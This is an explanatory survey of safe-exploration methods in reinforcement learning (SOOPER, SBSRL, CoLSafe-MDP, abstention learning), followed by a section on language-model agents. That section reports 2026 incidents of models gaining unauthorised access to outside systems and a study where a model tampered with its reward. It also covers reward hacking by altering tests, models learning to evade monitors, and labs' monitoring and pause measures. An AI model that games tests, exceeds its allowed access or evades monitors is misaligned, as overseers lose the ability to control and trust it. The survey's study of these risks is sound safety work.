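In 2017, Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause combined a learned dynamics model with a region of guaranteed stability, from which the controller always brings the system back to its target. They used a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, like a height in a bowl. If this number falls at every step from every state below a certain threshold, a system that starts below the threshold never rises above it.

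Because the dynamics are uncertain, the height must decrease under all plausible dynamics. At a height of 4, the model might predict a next height of 3.5 with an error of at most 0.3, so even the worst case, 3.8, is a decrease. At a height of 9, a prediction of 8.8 with an error of up to 0.5 allows a rise to 9.3, so the certified region must end below 9. Data from inside the region reduce the error and let the region grow.

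*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* points out that this method needs someone to reset the system at every time step and that it computes the safe region on a grid of states, which is impractical with many state variables.

ActSafe, which Yarden As, Krause and others published in 2025, limits the expected cost of an episode instead. It first selects behaviour that takes the robot where the model is most uncertain, without regard to the task, provided that a pessimistic estimate of the cost stays within the budget. It then maximises reward. ActSafe has guarantees of safety and of a near-optimal final policy, but the robot may perform its task badly throughout the exploration phase.

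### SOOPER's running count of cost

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a backup policy that is safe but performs poorly. Engineers can train this policy cautiously in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether the robot could take that action, hand over to the backup policy and still stay within its cost budget $d$:

$$\Phi_t=\underbrace{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}}+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t).$$

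The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later costs less weight. The cost so far comes from what has happened in this rollout, and $Q_n$ is a pessimistic prediction of what is still to come:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

This expectation is over trajectories that start with action $a$ in state $s$, then follow the backup policy under the model's predicted dynamics. Finding the worst plausible dynamics would be intractable, so SOOPER adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large enough, the result is at least as high as the worst-case cost.

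If $\Phi_t$ is below $d$, the new policy acts. Otherwise the backup policy does. GoSafeOpt switches to a backup policy when the robot strays too far from a recovery point, whereas SOOPER switches when the remaining budget might not cover the rest of the run.

### One rollout with a budget of 5

Suppose a car has a budget of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, and pays a cost whenever it touches an obstacle.

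| Step | Cost so far | Weight $\gamma^t$ | Pessimistic future cost $Q_n$ | Total $\Phi_t$ | Policy that acts | Actual cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | New | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.70 | New | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 4.0 | 4.14 | New | 2 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 0.729 | 4.0 | 5.44 | Backup | – |

The predicted future cost is 4.0 at both step 2 and step 3, but SOOPER allows only the action at step 2 because the car has used up more of its budget by step 3.

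The check at step 2 had already allowed enough cost for the handover. Its figure of 4.0 included the cost of 2 at that step, which left 2 for later steps. Measured from step 3, that is 2/0.9, or about 2.2. If the car reaches the state the model predicted, the backup policy can finish the run with a total cost of $2.52+0.729\times2.2$, or about 4.1.

The count cannot prevent a collision that the model fails to predict. If the car had hit a tyre at step 2, at a cost of 8, the total would have jumped from 0.90 to 7.38, and the handover would have come too late to prevent the collision.

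### Planning up to the handover

SOOPER trains the new policy in a version of the model where each run ends as soon as the robot would have to hand over to the backup policy. The new policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup policy would get from there. This builds the budget into the simulation, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the planning problem without a separate constraint.

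Suppose a shortcut between the tyres would earn a reward of 20, but the car would have to hand over to the backup policy after earning 4. If the backup policy would earn at least 6 more, the shortcut scores 4 + 6 = 10, ignoring discounting. A wider route that earns 13 without a handover scores higher, so the car learns to take it.

SOOPER also gives a bonus for uncertainty. With $\tilde r$ as the reward in the planning problem, the new policy maximises

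$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+(\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

An unfamiliar route with a predicted reward of 11 and a bonus of 3 would score 14, so the car would try it next. The data from that attempt reduce both the bonus and the penalty in $Q_n$. If the route is safe, the handover comes later or not at all. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER can therefore work on its task while expanding its range of safe behaviour.

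### What SOOPER's theorems guarantee

With probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER keeps the expected discounted cost within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. The backup policy must be safe under all dynamics that are plausible at the start. The model must also be calibrated, meaning the true dynamics lie within its bounds for all states, actions and episodes at once.

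The theorem also prescribes the penalty weight:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's upper limit, $d_S$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the noise level. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, seven state variables, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the weight is about 7,200. Even an uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add about 720 to the predicted cost. The true discounted cost cannot exceed 100 in this case, so with any budget below that the new policy would never act. The researchers tested different penalty weights on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. Larger weights made SOOPER meet the budget more consistently, and smaller ones gave higher reward.

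A second theorem limits the total shortfall in reward over $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy:

$$R(N)\le O\big(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt N\big).$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain. The average shortfall per episode is guaranteed to approach zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. For the squared exponential kernel it does, but only when $N$ is extremely large. With seven state variables, two controls and all constant factors set to 1, the bound on the average shortfall drops below 1 only after about $10^{184}$ episodes. The theorem shows that SOOPER will not get permanently stuck at a poor policy, but experiments are needed to measure how fast it learns.

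### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The practical version replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of separately trained neural networks, whose disagreement measures uncertainty. It also learns the reward and cost functions.

In simulation, the researchers trained backup policies under altered dynamics and let SOOPER continue under the true ones. They used five tasks, including the cart and pole, a humanoid and a race car, with five random seeds each. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and with two standard methods for constrained problems, neither of which guarantees safety during training. SOOPER met the budget throughout training on every task. No other method that met it on a given task clearly outperformed SOOPER on that task.

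These results concern each policy's average cost, which the researchers estimated from 128 runs. They added up costs without discounting, whereas the theorem bounds the discounted total.

To test parts of the algorithm separately, the researchers kept the running count but replaced the planning problem with a standard constrained solver. The robots stayed safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward. In another test, the researchers halved the size of the goal that a simulated robot had to reach. A hand-written backup policy that only braked kept the cost within the budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with SOOPER's backup policy, which had already learned to reach a larger goal and so also gave the robot a starting point for exploration.

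In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control steps per second. Delays in the controls and the motion-tracking system made this harder. The cost function included a penalty for hitting a tyre, which increased with the car's kinetic energy, and another for leaving the permitted area.

The backup policy came from a physics-based simulator. Over five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the backup policy's reward, and the average measured cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. In another five runs, the backup policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. SOOPER again improved on it while meeting the budget.

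### Checking a policy against sampled dynamics

An uncertainty penalty can make a method overly cautious, because it penalises policies even where an error in the model would do no harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each new policy on a finite set of possible dynamics instead. Krause is also an author of this paper.

Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ random functions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ from a Gaussian process. Each describes one complete way the robot might behave. In one of them the car's tyres might grip well, and in another they might slip in every bend. Before episode $n$, SBSRL simulates each candidate policy $\pi$ in all of them and requires

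$$J_c(\pi,f_n^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected cost and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. As data arrive, SBSRL clips each function to the model's current confidence bounds. This rules out behaviour that the data contradict, so the test becomes less strict over time.

With enough samples, at least one is very close to the true dynamics. Nobody knows which one, so the policy must satisfy the safety constraints under all of them, with a margin $\Delta$ to cover the remaining difference between that sample and the truth. A finite set of samples can therefore replace the search for the worst plausible dynamics.

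SBSRL also requires exploration: in each episode, the policy must encounter a minimum total uncertainty along its predicted path. Suppose the minimum is 0.5, and the policy with the highest reward, 12, would encounter only 0.2. SBSRL would instead choose a policy with a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.6. If the highest-reward policy already reached 0.5, SBSRL would keep it. The search ends when no safe policy can reach the minimum, because too little is left to learn.

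With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy that SBSRL runs has an expected cost within the budget, though Vignola and colleagues state that an individual run can exceed it. The search also ends after a finite number of episodes, with a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach. As with SafeOpt, there may be a better policy that safe changes cannot reach.

### How many samples the theory needs

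Let $\zeta$ be the largest error allowed between the closest sample and the true dynamics, for each of $d_x$ state variables. The required number of samples is

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)} .$$

Here $B$ bounds the RKHS norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the model's starting prediction. The term $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a function drawn from the zero-mean Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere.

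Suppose this probability is 5%, with one state variable and $B=2$. The formula multiplies 5% by $e^{-2}$ because the true function may differ from the starting prediction, so each sample has at least a 0.67% chance of being close enough. About 680 samples then give a 99% chance that at least one is close enough. With four state variables, a sample must be close in all four at once, which raises the number of samples needed to about 2.2 billion.

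The safety margin makes the requirement much stricter. For an episode of $T$ steps, with a maximum cost per step of $C_{\max}$ and a noise level of $\sigma_w$, it is

$$\Delta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

The margin grows with $T^2$ because an error can occur at any of the $T$ steps and can affect the cost of all later steps. With 100 steps, four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a noise level of 0.1, the closest sample must be within 0.000005 of the truth to keep the margin down to 1. If the Gaussian process has a standard deviation of 1, the formula then requires more than $10^{25}$ samples.

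Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples required can be large, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. They used 30 with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. Their safety theorem therefore explains why the method makes sense but does not cover the experiments.

### From thirty samples to five networks

SBSRL with Gaussian processes met the budget in every episode on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five random seeds each. It also came close to the best achievable reward. A version that checked the constraint only on the model's average prediction violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes.

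The main experiments simplified the sampling by drawing each transition separately. A simulated car could therefore have good grip at one step and poor grip at the next, so errors may cancel out over a run instead of building up. In a separate comparison, drawing complete functions once at the start also produced no violations, while redrawing them for every episode produced small violations on the cart task.

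The neural-network version used five networks, each counted as one sample. On five simulated robots, with 25 runs per task, it met the budget throughout online training and earned more reward than SOOPER. The researchers built SOOPER's backup policy from the same recorded data they used to prepare SBSRL. SOOPER is meant to use a carefully designed backup policy, so the result may be different with one.

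They then tested SBSRL on the race car task. To allow for delays, they gave the networks a short history of the car's movements and controls, which increased the number of input values from nine to 45.

| | SOOPER, simulator | SOOPER, recorded data | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Backup policy from a physics-based simulator | Backup policy from 25,000 real steps | Model and cost estimates from 25,000 real steps |
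| Runs | 5 | 5 | 3, with 75 episodes each |
| Comparison | Backup policy | Backup policy | Same method, using only the average cost prediction |
| Average cost | Within budget | Within budget | Within budget, and lower than in the comparison |
| Final reward | About twice the backup policy's | Higher than the backup policy's | Higher than the initial policy's |

Both versions started from the same data, so the comparison in the last column suggests that checking all five networks, not just their average, made the real car safer.

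The hardware evidence is still limited. The published curves average three or five runs, which can hide a hard collision in one of them, and SBSRL's budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. The robot was small, the obstacles were tyres, and each episode ended with a reset. Vignola and colleagues note that manual resets are difficult in practice, and neither method yet handles a robot that has to keep operating without them.

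### When the model is confidently wrong

Both SOOPER and SBSRL depend on a calibrated model. For a Gaussian process, calibration follows from a bound on the RKHS norm, which engineers can rarely supply. There is no comparable proof for neural networks. Vignola and colleagues describe their neural-network version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

An ensemble detects uncertainty only when its networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Suppose five networks predict stopping distances of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres because all the recorded driving took place on a clean floor. Their standard deviation is less than 2 cm, so even a $\beta$ of 3 gives a worst case of about 1.05 metres, though the car might need 1.3 metres on a dusty floor.

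Five samples would be too few even if each were a perfect random draw from the dynamics consistent with the data. If the true dynamics were like a sixth draw, any policy chosen in advance would have a one in six chance of a higher cost in reality than in all five samples. With 30 samples, the chance would be one in 31. Choosing a policy because it does well on the samples makes underestimating its cost more likely, although a generous margin below the budget can compensate.

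Engineers can partly test calibration by setting aside some recorded steps and counting how often the true next state falls outside the predicted range. They can then widen the range until it contains the right share. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* mentions such corrections as an option. But a range that covers 99% of the recorded steps still does not meet the theorem's requirement. The recordings also have no data on manoeuvres the car has never tried, which exploration will add.

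The experiments support calibration only indirectly. The versions that ignored uncertainty had higher costs, so the ensembles' disagreement must contain useful information. SOOPER also stayed within its budget when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that ranged from −1 to 1, although its backup policies had trained without them. The researchers attribute this to sufficiently cautious backup policies, so some of the observed safety may come from those policies rather than from accurate uncertainty estimates.

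### A cheaper estimate with a proven bound

The researchers gave up Gaussian processes on the race car mainly because of computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with an estimate that takes much less computation and still has a proven error bound. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the safety of a state by averaging the measurements taken within a fixed distance $b$ of it.

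For each state, the algorithm stores only a few running totals. A new measurement changes the totals of nearby states, so an update takes the same time after a million measurements as after ten. If $N$ nearby measurements count equally, the error is at most

$$Lb+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\Big(\frac{2|\mathcal S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\Big)},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, $\sigma$ the noise level and $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states. This holds for all states and times at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and it needs no bound on the RKHS norm. In the paper's test on a grid of 400 states, the bound is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement and 0.10 after 100. It can never fall below $Lb=0.08$, because the average includes neighbouring states whose true values may differ.

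CoLSafe-MDP uses these bounds much as SafeMDP does, and lets the robot enter a state only if the state is safe and the robot can return from it. Murali and colleagues compared it in simulation with the algorithm from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which uses Gaussian processes. On Martian terrain data, CoLSafe-MDP explored with 0.79 seconds of computing time and no safety violations, while the older algorithm took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The faster estimate needed more steps to enlarge the safe set, which is a disadvantage on a real rover, where driving takes far longer than computing.

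The paper also claims that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 compared with 674. But the stated map has only 1,600 states, a sixth of them unsafe, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

CoLSafe-MDP cannot yet replace the neural networks on the race car. It requires a finite set of states and advance knowledge of where each action leads. On a fine grid over the car's seven state variables and two controls, the 25,000 recorded steps would leave most combinations without a nearby measurement, and the error bound for those combinations would be infinite.

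## Language-model agents trained with access to real systems

The race car's worst rollouts could end in a hard collision with a tyre. Language models that run programs also learn from rollouts, and if the computer they use is connected to other computers, a bad rollout can do damage far outside the laboratory.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues list safe exploration among five practical research problems. Their example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Designers can forbid a few known dangers in advance, but they argue that this becomes harder as agents grow more autonomous and work in more complex settings, because nobody can list every possible disaster.

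### How a tool-using model learns from its trials

A tool-using language model, or agent, writes text, and a program around it runs any commands in that text, such as one to execute code or open a file. The program returns the result as more text, and the model continues until the task ends. The state is all the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. A grader, such as a set of software tests, then scores the rollout.

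In a typical training method, the model attempts the same task several times. If $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $\bar R$ the average score, training changes the model in the direction

$$\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(\text{attempt } i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model produces the actions in that attempt. Attempts that score above average become more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the two successes get a weight of 0.75 and the failures −0.25. If one of the successes altered the tests instead of repairing the software, it gets the same 0.75. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

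A language-model agent explores by chance, because it draws each word from a probability distribution. SafeOpt checks that a setting is safe before trying it, but the agent's training has no such check unless engineers add one. If the model writes a certain harmful command in one of every 100,000 attempts, the command will appear about ten times in a million attempts. Whenever an attempt containing the command scores well, training makes the command more likely.

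If an agent damages an isolated computer, engineers can delete the damaged copy and start again, but they cannot do this for other people's computers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company counted its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work because they can combine a very capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Long tasks add to the risk because, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes, a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

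### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems or the internet during evaluations and training. It is unclear whether these incidents count as exploration in the technical sense. Evaluations do not normally update the model, so it does not learn from what it tries. A model that breaks a rule to finish its task may also be exploiting behaviour that earlier training rewarded, rather than exploring.

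An experiment by Anthropic supports the second explanation. The company trained a model on 80 environments (tasks with their tools and graders) that allowed cheating. In simulated scenarios, this model attacked simulated outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. However, the researchers had picked the environments for their flaws, and Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the only cause of the incidents.

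*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes Anthropic's response to the incidents. The company had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect attempts to leave the permitted area. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, from reward hacking to broken tasks.

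On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI later said that the pause had not halted all research. In September it again stopped training its most capable models, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

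During the second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is hard to foresee.

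*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that the guidelines also require a second team member to write a dissenting assessment of each safety case, and that any senior reviewer can veto the training run. A run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

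By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further, concluding in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should have no live internet access. It has since proposed common capability thresholds, which a company could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced. The article also reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any incident. This delay has little direct bearing on exploration, because a model in pre-training learns to predict text and takes no actions.

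### Which assumptions carry over from robots

The loose counterpart of the safe seed is the model before the training run, confined to a sealed environment. The engineers who tuned the quadrotor knew that its first gains kept it in the air, but nobody can check a language model's behaviour on every task. Even if 10,000 independent test runs caused no harm, the true rate of harmful rollouts could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 in a million, at 95% confidence. Tests can also miss the relevant behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Because the model's behaviour is still uncertain during training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage.

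Language-model agents mostly lack a measurable safety constraint. Unlike a car's distance from a wall, whether an action was authorised can't be measured with a sensor. Each command in a series may be harmless, so OpenAI argues that safeguards must also assess the outcome the whole series is working towards. Its monitors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. This takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. The resulting judgement can still be wrong, and it gives little indication of how close a harmless action came to the limit.

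Training can also make the measurement less reliable. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, it may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding harm. In the race car example, nothing rewarded hiding wheel slip from the sensors. Anthropic adapted its training classifier to avoid encouraging evasion, and OpenAI's guidelines keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning.

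SafeOpt and LoSBO certify new settings by assuming that nearby settings give similar results, but an agent's commands have no dependable counterpart to this smoothness. Two commands can differ by a few characters, yet one deletes a temporary folder and the other an entire disk. Keeping changes to the policy small does not solve the problem either. Suppose training raises the probability of a disastrous action in some state from one in a million to one in 10,000 and leaves the relative probabilities of all other actions unchanged. The action is now 100 times as likely in that state, but the divergence between the old and new policies there is only about 0.0004, far below the limit of 0.01 in the earlier example of constrained policy optimisation.

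The nearest equivalent of a backup policy is a mechanism that blocks an action or stops the run. In its test environments, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks a suspicious command before it runs and ends the task. This resembles GoSafeOpt's check, which switches to a backup policy before the robot reaches danger. Human intervention is slower. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI can now halt further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, which would allow three or four actions. But the command can be given only after the problem is detected, and it cannot recall what the agent has already sent.

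Engineers can undo changes to a model by restoring an earlier saved version. In February, Anthropic did this after noticing signs of reward hacking in a training run, discarding three days of training. Engineers can reset a sealed sandbox just as easily. They cannot recall data that has leaked to outsiders, and such a leak can harm other people, whereas a rover stuck in a crater does not.

Cutting off internet access during training deals with most of these gaps by turning training into a kind of simulation, where failures should do no harm. Safety then depends on that isolation holding. The model also does not interact with live systems until after training, a stage the September guidelines do not cover.

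### Abstaining when a loss could be unlimited

The damage from a single action by an agent on a live system may also be impossible to bound. Methods that allow a limited number of accidents, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, need such a bound to calculate how often they may explore. *Learning When Not to Learn* (October 2025) drops the assumption that damage is bounded and lets the learner decline to act.

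In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The learner acts by following a policy it already has, which works on familiar inputs but may behave unpredictably on others. Each input is a point in $n$ dimensions, drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The origin is the reference input, where acting gives a positive reward, and distance from it measures how unfamiliar an input is. As before, $L$ limits how fast the reward can change with distance.

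Liaw and Plaut first prove that some caution is necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, there is a reward function under which any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. Ordinary learning algorithms, which begin by trying every action, can fail in this way.

Their own algorithm sets a trusted region around the origin with radius $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into cubes of side $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps an average reward $\hat\mu$ for each cube. Inside the region, it acts unless

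$$\hat\mu+\gamma(k)+L\sqrt n\,w<0 .$$

The margin $\gamma(k)$ covers the uncertainty after $k$ actions in the cube and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$. The last term covers differences within the cube. Suppose the average is −3, the last term is 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 4 after one action. The sum is 1.5, so the learner acts again. After four actions, $\gamma$ has fallen to 2. If the average is still −3, the sum is −0.5, and the learner abstains in that cube from then on.

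SafeOpt tries a setting only after using data to certify that it is safe. Under this rule, the learner instead acts inside the trusted region until there is enough data to certify harm. It therefore makes mistakes, but the region limits their size. With $L=1$, one dimension and 1,000 rounds, the expected loss from a single action is at most about 7. The learner never acts on an input at distance 1,000, where the loss could be 999.

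The guarantee limits expected regret, measured against the better of acting and abstaining in every round:

$$\mathbb E[R_T]\le C\,\Big[(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(\sigma^2+L)\;T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}+p_T\,T\Big].$$

Here $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $T$, $\sigma$ is the noise level, and $p_T$ is the probability that an input lies outside the trusted region. For any fixed distribution, the average regret per round tends to zero. The second term is the regret from abstaining. If the probability of an input beyond distance $r$ is $1/r^2$, the learner would abstain on about 5,200 inputs in a million rounds, losing at most 1 each time.

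The first term makes the guarantee weak when inputs have many dimensions. With all constant factors set to 1, it falls below $T$, the most a learner can lose by always abstaining, after about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about $10^{390}$ rounds in ten. Language-model inputs have far more than ten dimensions.

The other assumptions are also difficult to transfer. The learner must know the noise level and $L$, which requires a smoothness that computer commands lack. An agent's inputs are not independent draws, because each depends on its last action. Liaw and Plaut also exclude inescapable states. Abstaining can itself cause harm, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave staff unable to use either copy.
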